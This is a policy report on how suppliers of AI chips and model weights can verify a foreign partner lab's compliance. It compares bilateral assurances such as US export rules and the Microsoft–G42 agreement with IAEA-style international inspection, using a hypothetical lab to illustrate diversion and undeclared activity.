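# Verifying safeguards in joint AI research: bilateral assurances and international inspection

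## What is shared with a partner lab and what it means to verify its use

Artificial intelligence (AI) research often crosses borders. A company or government in one country (the supplier) provides chips, a trained model or know-how to a laboratory in another (the partner lab), and the supplier's own staff sometimes work alongside the lab's. The supplier normally attaches conditions, such as a ban on reselling the chips or letting certain foreign companies use them. To verify compliance, the supplier relies on the lab's assurances and on checks the supplier carries out itself. In nuclear trade, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provide further evidence by visiting reactors and fuel plants on behalf of many states. No international inspectorate has the right to enter a data centre and see what runs there.

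The best-documented cases are in the Persian Gulf. In November 2025 the US government allowed G42, of Abu Dhabi, and Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, to buy advanced Nvidia chips. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) gives a ceiling of 35,000 chips for each company. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* gives the ceiling as the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GB300 chips and makes the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department both sets these terms and checks compliance, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US controls on such exports. How much these checks can verify depends on what the lab has received.

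### Three goods and how a lab can misuse them

Compute means the AI chips used to train and run models, and the processing done on them. A lab can resell chips or ship them to a forbidden country. It can also keep the chips and rent out processing time over the internet to a company that the supplier has barred, or use them itself for research that the agreement forbids, such as work on weapons. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) similarly divides checks on exported chips into checks of location, user and use. Only resale and shipment move hardware, so an inspector who finds every chip in place has learned almost nothing about who used the chips or for what.

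Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who holds a copy can run the model, modify it, or train it further (fine-tuning) for purposes the supplier would have refused. Copying leaves the original in place, so an inventory of the kind that works for chips will not show that a copy was taken. *Jais 3* (2026) gives a benign example of how much additional training can change a model. Its developers started from finished models called K2 Horizon, which the Institute of Foundation Models at MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi's AI university, had published under an open licence. They raised the average score on Arabic tests by 9 to 35 points, depending on the model. Anyone else can repeat or extend the work because every part of the starting point is public, which also means that inspectors have no custody to verify.

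The third good is research results: training methods, experimental findings, and whatever the lab's staff learn by working next to the supplier's. A supplier can stop sharing these but cannot take back what the partner has already learned. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, rate agreements to transfer knowledge or resources as verifiable today only where the sending state finds the risk of misuse tolerable. They expect better tools to help a little, but later misuse to remain the limiting factor. They are more optimistic about projects in which states pool resources in a common institution, because such institutions tend to be designed to give members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the pool. A joint project can take either form. Most of the difficulty comes with transfers, where the goods are on the partner's premises and the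 partner's staff run them.

Theft by outsiders is a separate problem from misuse by the partner lab. *Control of Proliferation*, a chapter of a 1977 American study of nuclear weapons, observes that supplier and recipient both want to keep thieves out, but share no such interest when the recipient government is itself the suspect. The same holds for a partner lab. A supplier can expect the lab's help in installing good locks and screening staff, which protect weights against a burglar but do little to stop the lab's own management from misusing them.

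### Joint research in practice

There is little published evidence on joint research. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, examined four of the main US deals in the Gulf, all centred on chips, data centres and cloud hosting. US firms often keep control of the cloud service and the models, while the Gulf partner pays for the buildings and hosts the machines. Three other arrangements come closer to shared research, and they transfer quite different things.

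The first is Jais 2, an Arabic language model announced by the US chipmaker Cerebras, the G42 company Inception, and the Institute of Foundation Models. The developers did nearly all the training in the United States on Condor Galaxy 1 and 2, two supercomputers that, according to *Jais 2* (2026), each link 64 Cerebras machines. Middle East AI News' *Cerebras to expand AI infrastructure to the UAE* attributes the lack of such systems in the Emirates to US licensing limits, and Semafor's *US chipmaker and key Abu Dhabi AI partner plots UAE expansion* says G42 keeps a significant part of its computing capacity in America. The Emirati side could therefore use the compute without the chips crossing a border, which removes the risk of resale abroad but not the risk of forbidden research. The developers released the model's weights openly.

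A second case is the laboratory that Nvidia and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII) opened in September 2025. Cyprus Mail's *Nvidia partners with Abu Dhabi's TII for AI and robotics research hub* (2025) reports that Nvidia contributes models and computing power, including a small chip for robots called Thor. According to Verdict, teams from both organisations work there. Know-how therefore passes between them daily, whether or not any document provides for it. Of the three goods, this lab mostly shares compute and research results.

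OpenAI's work with G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE government is the nearest thing to a jointly tuned frontier model, meaning one derived from the most capable current models. Albergotti (2026) reports in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that the aim is a model fluent in the local dialect, which may also carry local content restrictions. OpenAI makes such changes itself by further training the existing model, and Albergotti describes no handover of weights. A supplier that keeps the weights on its own machines has much less to verify, because it can log the partner's queries and cut off access if it objects to them.

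### Assurance and verification

An assurance is a promise about how the lab will use shared goods, whether or not anyone checks. Assurances are common in export law. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) describes a US licence exception that lets exporters send certain software and technology without a licence if they first obtain a written assurance about re-exports, including re-exports of what the recipient makes directly from them. Such a document defines the limits on the recipient and gives the supplier legal grounds to act after a breach, but it contains no evidence that the recipient complied.

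Harack and colleagues define verification as any process by which states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement. Avellar sets a higher bar, requiring information that determines "with a high degree of confidence" whether someone has violated export controls. Under either definition, the evidence has to be at least partly independent of the partner's word, because otherwise the supplier is still relying on a promise. A state can collect some of this evidence alone, from satellite images or intelligence. But it is hard to tell from outside what chips are computing, and Harack and colleagues conclude that unilateral methods are of limited use there. The lab therefore has to act as what they call a "Prover" and show a "Verifier" that it complies.

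A plan that G42 announced in February 2026 falls between the two. G42 intends to verify the location of its US chips, log their use continuously and track computing work cryptographically. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a congressional committee that the scheme was voluntary and could give American policymakers "total transparency". As announced, the plan is an assurance that verification will follow. Even once it is running, G42 will be producing the records about itself, and their value will depend on whether anyone else can test the instruments.

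Inspectors also look for both diversion and undeclared activity. Diversion is the movement of declared goods to a forbidden place, user or purpose. Undeclared activity is forbidden work at sites, or with goods, that the lab never reported. An inspector looks for diversion by checking a list of declared goods. Undeclared activity isn't on that list, so an inspector can audit a declared data centre perfectly and never learn that the lab has a second one.

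### What the AI debate borrows from nuclear inspection

Much of this vocabulary comes from IAEA safeguards. Safeguards are the rules, records, measurements and inspections that together show whether goods stay in permitted use. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons accept them on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. Each of these states declares what it holds, receives and sends out. IAEA inspectors then measure the material, compare the accounts, attach seals, install surveillance and take environmental samples. The Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* explains that inspectors must judge whether the declaration is correct, to expose diversion, and whether it is complete, to expose undeclared material. For plutonium that has not been in a reactor since its separation, the agency aims to detect the diversion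 of 8 kilograms within one month. That is roughly the amount at which a bomb becomes possible, a threshold for which AI has no agreed equivalent.

For decades the agency was much better equipped to check the list than to look beyond it. In 1977 neither the IAEA nor Euratom, its European counterpart, had authority to search for clandestine weapons facilities, according to *Control of Proliferation*. In 1991 the IAEA discovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq, and in 1997 the agency's governing board approved the Model Additional Protocol. States join this agreement voluntarily, but once a state brings it into force, it must give inspectors more information and access to more places so that they can look for undeclared activity.

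An older type of agreement, which the IAEA still applies in India, Pakistan and Israel, covers only the materials, equipment and facilities that it names. A chip export licence is more like this older type than the treaty system. It applies to the supplier's own goods at a covered site, a place that the agreement opens to inspection, and gives no general right to inspect other activities of the lab or its government.

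### Four questions inside "bilateral or international"

Deciding whether checks on AI should be bilateral or international involves at least four separate choices, though people often argue as if there were only one. An arrangement can be bilateral on one of these choices and international on another.

1. Who writes the rule? The US government wrote the conditions for G42 and Humain. The parties to a treaty can write one rule for all of them.
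2. Who inspects? Avellar names three candidates for chip exports: BIS, the exporting company, or an independent auditor with BIS accreditation, a system that does not yet exist. All three would work within the supplier's own system of controls. An IAEA inspector answers to an organisation of more than 170 states.
3. Who sees the findings? Helberg spoke of American policymakers when he described the G42 plan. The IAEA's board has 35 member states and can report a violation to the UN Security Council, which makes a quiet settlement between two friendly governments harder.
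4. Who punishes? A supplier can stop deliveries by itself. The IAEA has little power of this kind, and sanctions have to come from states.

The 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme combined national and international roles. Six powers negotiated the limits with Iran, the Security Council asked the IAEA to monitor them, and in 2018 the United States decided on its own to withdraw. In AI, the agreement between Microsoft and G42 is a contract between two companies, but Chavez notes that it allows for international arbitration in London.

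Different answers lead to three positions. One leaves all four matters to the supplier and its partner. Another would have an international body inspect and report to many states. The third keeps the rules bilateral but has outsiders apply them.

### A hypothetical partner lab

To compare these positions, suppose a partner lab in a country on good terms with the supplier has 35,000 GB300 chips, a copy of one frontier model's weights, and a second model that its staff and the supplier's staff fine-tuned together from the first. The agreement covers one data centre. It forbids resale, access for listed third parties, weapons research, and moving either model out of the building. None of the real arrangements described above gives a partner all of this.

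The hypothetical lab has as many chips as the November 2025 ceiling allowed. That ceiling probably no longer limits G42, which has had licence-free access to advanced chips since July 2026. According to the Federal Register, this approval ends on April 6, 2027 unless G42 becomes a US company or applies successfully to keep it. The number of chips is still realistic for a lab. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) describes Humain's latest plan with Nvidia, which covers about 27,000 more chips. The plan's first phase needs 14 megawatts for about 6,000 chips of the same Blackwell generation, and at that ratio the hypothetical lab would draw about 80 megawatts. A site that draws that much power is hard to hide, but the model weights would probably fit on a few portable drives.

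The lab could break the agreement through diversion or undeclared activity. Shipping 500 chips to a buyer abroad is diversion, and a count of the chips would reveal it. Renting processing time to a front company for a barred firm is also diversion, but a count would miss it because the chips stay in place. If an employee carries out a copy of the weights and the lab runs it at a second site on chips from another source, that is undeclared activity, and the supplier's list of its own chips would not help detect it.

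The jointly fine-tuned model poses a particular problem because the partner lab helped make it and may feel entitled to use it freely, as it would not with the supplier's original. But a fine-tuned model can keep most of its base model's abilities. The *Jais 3* models, for example, inherited K2 Horizon's ability to reason and to carry out tasks as an agent. If the agreement protects only the original weights, the lab could comply fully and still pass on much of what the supplier wanted to protect.

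## The case for bilateral assurances and the supplier's own checks

Before any inspector arrives, the hypothetical lab's supplier knows how many chips it shipped, to which address and what they can do, and it trained the first model itself. People who would leave verification to the supplier cite this knowledge. They add that, without a treaty, a supplier can change its terms within days and stop deliveries if it dislikes the partner's answers.

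Most advocates of bilateral assurances work for the governments and companies that make the deals. Microsoft (2025), explaining its investments in the Emirates, argued that trade in chips and models requires "clear rules and agreements, coupled with effective compliance systems". The systems it then described were its own and G42's. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented its 2024 programme for foreign data centres as an exchange, in which operators commit to American security requirements and get easier, more predictable deliveries. G42's voluntary plan to log the use of its chips makes sense as part of a similar exchange, because a customer that wants more chips next year has a reason to offer evidence now. The Emirati government contributes its own export controls. When BIS relaxed its rules for the UAE in July 2026, it called the country a regional leader in such controls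 in the Federal Register.

### Records and speed

A supplier government can collect records from both ends of a sale. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) required a company that re-exported chips to an approved data centre to report their quantity, value and destination every six months. The data centre reported separately what it had received, when, and who had taken delivery. If the first report listed 1,000 chips and the second 900, officials would know to investigate the difference. The IAEA compares accounts of nuclear material in much the same way, but states first had to agree to submit them. A government that already licenses the trade can make the reports a condition of sale.

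The United States has also changed its terms faster than a treaty body could. The July 2026 rule took effect on July 10, four days before its formal publication, and BIS sought no public comment because US law exempts export rules from the usual procedure. BIS filed the next major rule on November 16, and it took effect three days later. By comparison, the IAEA's board took six years after the discovery in Iraq to approve the Model Additional Protocol.

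Speed doesn't always help verification, though. The US government introduced on-site reviews of foreign data centres in October 2024 and abolished the programme about two years later, and no other state had a vote on either decision.

### Counting server racks

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued in 2025 that inspectors can easily check for diversion by keeping track of the servers in a data centre. According to The National (2025), he complained that smuggling stories make chips sound like "diamonds in a briefcase", when he sees them as closer to mainframe computers. He also said he knew the Gulf states would honour their security agreement.

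The numbers support him on bulk hardware. Nvidia sells the GB300 in liquid-cooled racks that hold 72 chips and weigh more than a tonne. The hypothetical lab's 35,000 chips would fill about 490 racks, which one person could count in an afternoon. If the lab shipped 500 chips abroad, seven racks would be missing. The lab could try to hide this by leaving empty cabinets or pulling chips out of many racks, so the inspector would have to look inside some of them and check serial numbers, which would take longer but still be possible.

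All 490 racks would still be in place, however, if the lab had rented processing time to a barred firm or copied the weights. The administration that Sacks advised has since acted on the rental problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule is meant to stop companies from getting around restrictions on chips by using data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI.)

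Sacks also assumed that someone would be allowed in to count the chips. When the Gulf deals were announced in May 2025, Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) reported that it was unclear whether there would be limits on who could access the chips on site and for what purpose. Whether US officials have a right of entry depends on the agreement or rule, and this has changed since 2024.

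### The Microsoft and G42 agreement

Despite its name, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement of April 2024, the best-known bilateral assurance in AI, is between two companies, Microsoft and G42, rather than their governments. In its announcement, Microsoft said the agreement was binding, backed assurances to the US and Emirati governments, and was "developed in close consultation with" both. Microsoft also bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board.

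Microsoft has made public the subjects of the agreement, which include building and network security, compliance with export rules, limits on passing technology on, data handling, and responsible AI. The agreement also covers "know your customer" checks, in which a company confirms who a customer is and who owns it before serving it. Both companies committed to meet or exceed US standards in all these areas. According to Microsoft, the drafters consulted members of Congress from both parties and changed the text in response.

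Microsoft's announcements do not give the agreement's clauses, so an outsider can't tell how deeply G42 must look into a customer's ownership, how soon it must report a security failure, or which breaches would entitle Microsoft to stop supplying it. Microsoft says it has built a compliance system based on "industry best practices and auditing standards", but does not name an auditor or say who reads the results. Only the two companies can use the agreement's arbitration clause. A government that is not a party to the agreement would have to act through its export licences.

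Microsoft's arrangement with G42 gives it more insight into its partner than most exporters have. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other important infrastructure onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud. A company that runs its partner's cloud can see which accounts exist and how much processing each one uses. A board member can also ask questions that a visiting inspector would not think of.

Microsoft also keeps control of many of the chips, running them in its own data centres and selling access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Under licences from the Biden administration it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the Emirates. Licences approved in September 2025 allow it to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, in the form of GB300s. This arrangement is the strongest version of the bilateral case, because the customer gets a service and the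 supplier mostly has to check its own machines. The hypothetical lab has its own chips and its own copy of the weights, so the supplier would have to rely much more on the same promises.

In May 2025 the two governments concluded a technology cooperation deal, which provided the direct state-to-state assurance that was missing in 2024. The July 2026 rule cites the resulting framework as the reason for giving approved Emirati buyers easier access to chips. A law firm's analysis of the rule, carried by Mondaq (2026), quotes BIS as justifying the UAE's special status partly by its "commitment to preventing the diversion and misuse of sensitive U.S. technology". The rule does not set out what the UAE has to do under the framework.

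### US rules since 2024

The Data Center Validated End-User programme, in force from October 2, 2024, had stronger published inspection terms than the rules that apply to G42 today. It let a foreign data centre receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment if the operator passed a review by the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. The operator had to list its current and prospective customers, disclose dealings with organisations on US blacklists, describe its security, and say how much compute its uses would need. The reviewers also considered whether the host government had given assurances about safe and secure use. An interested company's government had to approach Washington to provide these assurances.

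Approved operators also had to agree to on-site reviews by US officials, aimed at misuse as well as diversion. Every six months, operators had to report their inventory, their current customers and how they were using the compute. They could not move chips to another site in the same country unless that site was also authorised. An official could compare the operator's original estimate of what a research project needed with the latest report, then visit to ask about the difference. But the operator wrote both documents, so only the visit could produce independent evidence.

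In January 2025 the Biden administration divided the programme in two as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the new version was meant to account for cases where one company owns a data centre while others guard it, own the chips or use them. "Universal" status let companies from the US and certain allied and partner countries build in most of the world if they kept at least 75% of their controlled advanced chips in the US and those countries. "National" status covered named locations up to a set size. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

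For the rest of 2025 the US government worked licence by licence. It approved Microsoft's GB300 shipments in September and the sales to G42 and Humain in November. Microsoft says its licences came with "updated and stringent technology safeguards". The Commerce Department required security measures and reporting from G42 and Humain, but its announcement did not specify what either company had to report, how often, or whether US officials could visit. Licensing lets BIS set different conditions for a bank and a research lab, but it also means that few people outside a deal know its conditions.

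The July 2026 rule replaced individual licences for the most trusted Emirati buyers. It moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a category of close partners that qualify for more licence exceptions. It still requires a licence for advanced AI chips unless the final recipient and all the end users are on an approved list. The list covers Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, and eight US companies, among them Microsoft and OpenAI. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are listed for 270 days, until April 6, 2027.

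Other companies can apply to join, and BIS says it will look at their compliance capabilities and track record. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which took part in reviews under the 2024 programme, have no stated role. The rule doesn't require an approved company to admit inspectors or file regular reports on its customers. It also doesn't mention the conditions attached to G42's purchases in November 2025, so it is unclear from the text whether they still apply to chips delivered under that licence.

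The most recent change came on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers the use of restricted chips over the internet. It requires a licence for chips that an exporter knows will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. The provisions repealed with it included the Data Center Validated End-User programme and a control on model weights, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight.

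"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and the threshold is equal to about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch. Operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work among several sites, because linked data centres count as one.

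The rule also applies after the chips are delivered. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre with chips already installed needs a licence if it later starts to serve such customers above the threshold. Operators that were doing so before the rule was published have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. This strengthens bilateral control, because a supplier that licenses only shipments has no say over the chips after delivery.

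### Duties that still bind a partner

G42 is the most useful example, because it is on the approved list and receives chips without individual licences. The published rules in force in December 2026 leave it and its suppliers with these duties:

- G42 can't pass its chips to an unlisted company in the UAE without a licence. The waiver applies only if everyone who receives or uses them is on the list.
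- It needs US permission before giving Chinese or other restricted companies computing power above the November threshold. Being on the approved list does not exempt it from this control or from older controls on forbidden uses and users.
- It has to follow BIS guidance on checking customers. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the exporter must tell the recipient so and must keep records of the data centre's checks, including whether restricted parties own or control any of its customers.

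None of this gives US officials a right to enter G42's data centres or requires G42 to send Washington a regular inventory. BIS does have an export control officer in the UAE, who works with the Emirati authorities to monitor trade in sensitive goods. The US government can ask for an end-use check and treat a refusal as a reason not to renew G42's approval. The 2024 programme, by contrast, required operators to agree to on-site reviews before they received any chips. Confidential agreements may contain stronger duties, but outsiders can't rely on them.

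Customer checks by companies are now the main safeguard against forbidden users. The data centre checks its customers, the exporter reviews those checks, and BIS can ask the exporter for the records. If the data centre refuses to cooperate, Holland & Knight expect the exporter to be treated as if it knew about a forbidden use, while the National Law Review describes the refusal as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before going ahead. Either way, refusing puts the sale at risk, so the data centre has a strong reason to cooperate. It has less reason to look hard for a customer's hidden owner, because the exporter sees only what the data centre found.

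Saudi Arabia has no approved list of this kind, so Humain still depends on licences, and BIS can make inspection a condition of each one. A partner in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil has also needed a licence since November, unless it belongs to a US company and the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. How much a supplier can inspect therefore varies greatly between partners, and some of the closest partners have the fewest published duties.

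Under the rules that apply to G42, the hypothetical lab could break its agreement in ways that no US regulation would catch. It could rent the compute of 700 H100s to a barred Chinese firm and stay below the threshold. That is less than 2% of the lab's capacity and too little to train a frontier model from scratch in a reasonable time, but plenty to run or fine-tune one. The lab's contract with the supplier would forbid the rental, but someone would still have to notice it. The customer checks that BIS has built around the threshold are not designed to find breaches of a private contract.

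### What the supplier can withhold

The bilateral case depends more on what the partner stands to lose than on inspection rights. For example, the approved status of G42 and Core42 lapses automatically in April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. The companies can become "US companies", a term that the July rule leaves undefined, or apply to stay on the list. BIS can let the approval lapse without proving a violation, so the companies have a reason to answer every request for information before the deadline.

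BIS can also put pressure on the partner's government. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, or a lower status in the export control system. It can also blacklist individual companies or temporarily ban exports to them. The supplier can match its response to the offence, and a partner government that might otherwise ignore a company's small violation has reason to stop it. An international inspectorate would have to ask its member states to do any of this.

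There is some evidence that such pressure works. G42 used to work with Huawei, the Chinese technology company. Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East* reports that G42 agreed to use American rather than Chinese technology as part of its deal with Microsoft. This shows that a partner will make a large concession for American chips, and the United States obtained it without an inspectorate. But a change of suppliers is easy to observe from outside, so the case is much weaker evidence that a partner will keep a promise that is hard to check.

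Pressure also depends on the partner having no other good supplier. Combs (2026), in *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*, reports that Sacks regarded the decision to sell to the UAE as a turning point for American technology. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry newsletter, expected the deals to deepen the region's reliance on American hardware and software if Washington enforced tight security terms. ChinaTalk, which opposed the deals, argued in 2025 that China was so short of AI chips that each one it sent to the Gulf would leave one fewer at home. If that was right, the Gulf states had no good alternative, and Washington could have asked for more inspection than it has made public. This advantage will shrink if Chinese production catches up.

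How fast the supplier can act depends on what it has handed over. If the partner uses a model through the supplier's cloud, the supplier can close the account the same day. If the partner has the chips, they keep working after deliveries stop. The supplier can withhold spare parts, software updates and technical support, which would wear the site down over months, and it can refuse to sell the next generation. If the partner has copied the model weights, the supplier has nothing to withdraw. The hypothetical lab has both the chips and the weights, so after the last delivery the supplier's power over it comes mostly from future sales. A lab that expects to need more chips every year or two would take the threat of losing those sales seriously, but it might not deter a lab that has decided to use what it has for a single forbidden project.

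### Secret terms and third countries

One objection is that secret terms cannot reassure anyone outside the deal. A neighbour of the UAE can read the July and November rules, but Microsoft's announcements don't include the clauses of its agreement, and the rule that rewards the UAE's commitments doesn't give their details. If an American official says that G42 has complied, the neighbour can't tell what G42 was supposed to do or how closely anyone checked.

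A defender of bilateral arrangements can reply that they are meant to reassure the supplier, which owns the technology and fears losing it, rather than the neighbour. Some secrecy also protects the technology, since details of a data centre's access controls and camera locations would help a thief. The IAEA has the same problem. It publishes its safeguards agreements with states but keeps the detailed arrangements for individual plants confidential. Microsoft and G42 could similarly release the main text of their agreement and withhold the security annexes. They could also publish the auditor's name and a summary of each audit without involving an international body.

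This is a good reply where the danger is resale to China or theft of the supplier's models, because most third countries have little at stake and the United States has strong reasons to want the truth. It is weaker where other states fear uses that the supplier allows. Under the July rule, the Emirati Ministry of Defence and armed forces can receive advanced AI chips without a licence. An audit showing full compliance would not reassure a neighbour worried about Emirati military AI, even if the two governments published all of it, because the use that neighbour fears may be permitted.

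## The case for international inspection

An international inspector would report to the neighbour as well as the supplier. Most proposals for such an inspector take the IAEA as their model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the agency's monitoring system "a vital role model" for controlling compute.

Two publications from mid-2025 supply most of the technical case. In June, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* argued that an internationally accepted way to check developers' claims could give governments a "common, trusted source of information" and reduce the risk of an arms race. In July, Harack and colleagues concluded that states could verify rules on data-centre computing within a few years if they made a serious effort. Harack, Trager and two of their co-authors also took part in the expert discussion behind the Board's brief, so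 the agreement between the two publications is weaker evidence than it looks.

Neither publication calls for an AI version of the IAEA. The Board speaks for its own scientists, not for the UN, and Harack and colleagues take no position on whether an international institution is desirable. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) does propose an International AI Agency, which would set safeguard standards, spread access to the technology, and carry out monitoring and inspections.

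### Four arguments for an outside inspector

The most obvious reason to distrust a supplier's verdict on its partner is money. The supplier earns more the longer the partnership lasts, and a finding of misuse could end it, so the supplier has a motive to look less closely or to settle the matter quietly. It therefore shouldn't be the partner's only judge. Microsoft's stake in G42 and its seat on the board help it notice problems, but they also mean it loses money if a problem becomes public. Governments have a similar conflict. Leicht writes in *The Future of AI Export Deals* that senior US officials have repeatedly said that making the world run on American exports is their strategic priority. The argument is weak for resale to China, because a hidden breach of that kind hurts the supplier more than an exposed one, but it is much stronger for breaches that do the supplier little harm, such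 as forbidden research by a good customer.

Third countries have a different complaint. They bear some of the risk from the partner's AI, and they have little reason to accept a finding if they can see neither the evidence nor the rule behind it. A finding meant to reassure them must therefore come from someone who also reports to them. Harack and colleagues consider institutions especially valuable for complicated agreements among three or more states. However, inspectors can only apply the rule states have written, so even an international inspector could not reassure a neighbour about military uses that the agreement permits. To reassure the neighbour about those uses, states would also have to negotiate the rule internationally, which would probably be harder than agreeing on who inspects.

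If several suppliers sell similar chips and inspection is a burden, a partner will tend to choose the supplier that inspects least. A strict supplier then loses the sale without preventing any misuse. A single standard for all suppliers would remove this choice. The Board describes a related loophole, in which developers rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction to escape checks that depend on tracing hardware. Leicht sees the same pressure on sellers, and advises Washington to let some American companies operate abroad at a distance from the government, because wary customers might otherwise buy from China.

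Chinese suppliers would therefore need to accept a common standard, or partners could turn to them for easier terms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that chip export controls, which the US and its allies run without China, could encourage states to join the new agency. This incentive relies on the same power to withhold chips as the bilateral case, so states would have much less reason to join if good chips became available elsewhere.

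Finally, an international body could inspect suppliers. A supplier usually has more chips and stronger models than its partner. It also makes promises, but its inspectors have no reason to report on their employer. If those promises matter too, someone outside the supplier has to check them. Harack and colleagues point out that a state receiving chips may want proof that nobody has tampered with them, and that a state using a foreign model over the internet may want proof that the provider isn't copying its data. They cite a nuclear precedent in which the United States considered sharing technology to help Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons. The Pakistani government feared that the technology would let Washington block the weapons' use, and no method available at the time could settle the question. The hypothetical lab might have the same worry about its 35,000 chips.

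The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor precedent for inspecting suppliers, because the five nuclear powers it recognises choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors. If today's leading AI suppliers founded an agency, they might give themselves a similar exemption.

### What an AI inspectorate would need

Copying the IAEA's organisation would not be enough. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but inspectors of AI capabilities would have nothing equivalent to measure. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists three decisions that would turn the analogy into a plan: what inspectors certify, what triggers closer inspection, and how the response escalates. An inspectorate would also have six practical needs, which existing proposals cover unevenly.

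An international inspectorate would need a legal right of entry, because otherwise the lab could turn inspectors away. The most concrete account of what inspectors would do once inside is the *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. The *Summary* suggests that international inspectors could count chips, examine them for tampering, audit security and install cameras, perhaps under an arrangement like the START treaties on nuclear weapons. It doesn't say how much notice they would give or whether they could visit sites that a state had not declared. Access to undeclared sites would matter a great deal in the case of the hypothetical lab, since a copy of the weights could be running at a second site.

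Inspectors also need a declaration to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adopts the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations. The Board describes a possible procedure in which a developer would notify its government or a "designated international body" before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider would confirm this notice before granting access. The Board would start with large training runs only, but it doesn't set a size or name the body.

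This procedure works best when the developer rents its compute. The hypothetical lab owns its chips, so it would be confirming its own notice. Its joint fine-tuning project might also be too small to count. An inspectorate would have to supplement such notices with other records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a registry of chips to the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material, and power monitoring to its environmental samples.

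Harack and colleagues think states could set up checks by people fairly quickly, but that such checks are too unreliable and too great a security risk for an agreement to depend on them alone. They would use human assessors mainly to make overall judgments and to investigate when automated tests give a doubtful result. MIRI's summary and the Board's brief don't estimate how many inspectors would be needed or specify who would pay them. Recruitment could be awkward because many people who understand large AI clusters work for the companies they would have to inspect.

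To protect secrets, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre, which both sides would build, guard and monitor together, preferably in a country close to neither. The lab would send its model or records there, and both sides would approve the test programs before running them. Each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy the machines if the other tried to seize them. A more ambitious version would move much of the lab's ordinary AI work into the neutral centre, so that a state leaving the agreement would risk losing its compute.

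The reporting line determines how much the inspectorate sees for itself. Harack and colleagues distinguish direct verification, in which a foreign state or an international body examines the lab, from indirect verification, in which it relies on an intermediary such as the national regulator. International oversight of civil aviation resembles the indirect form. States can also send experts to assess one another, as they do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Harack and colleagues leave the choice open, but they expect the inspecting side to prefer direct verification because it gives more reliable information, and the inspected side to prefer indirect verification because it protects secrets better.

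The governing board would set the rules and decide when to change them. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, suggest building rules into the chips and letting an agreed number of representatives, perhaps appointed to an IAEA-style body, approve each update. They don't say who would have a seat or how many votes an update would need. If the board required unanimity, the supplier and the partner could each block any change. Harack and colleagues identify this problem in systems where several states jointly license chips, but they treat the general design of international institutions as a settled field and don't pursue it.

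### What exists in late 2026

The most prominent new arrangement between governments is the dialogue the United States and China announced in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which provide for talks on "risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).
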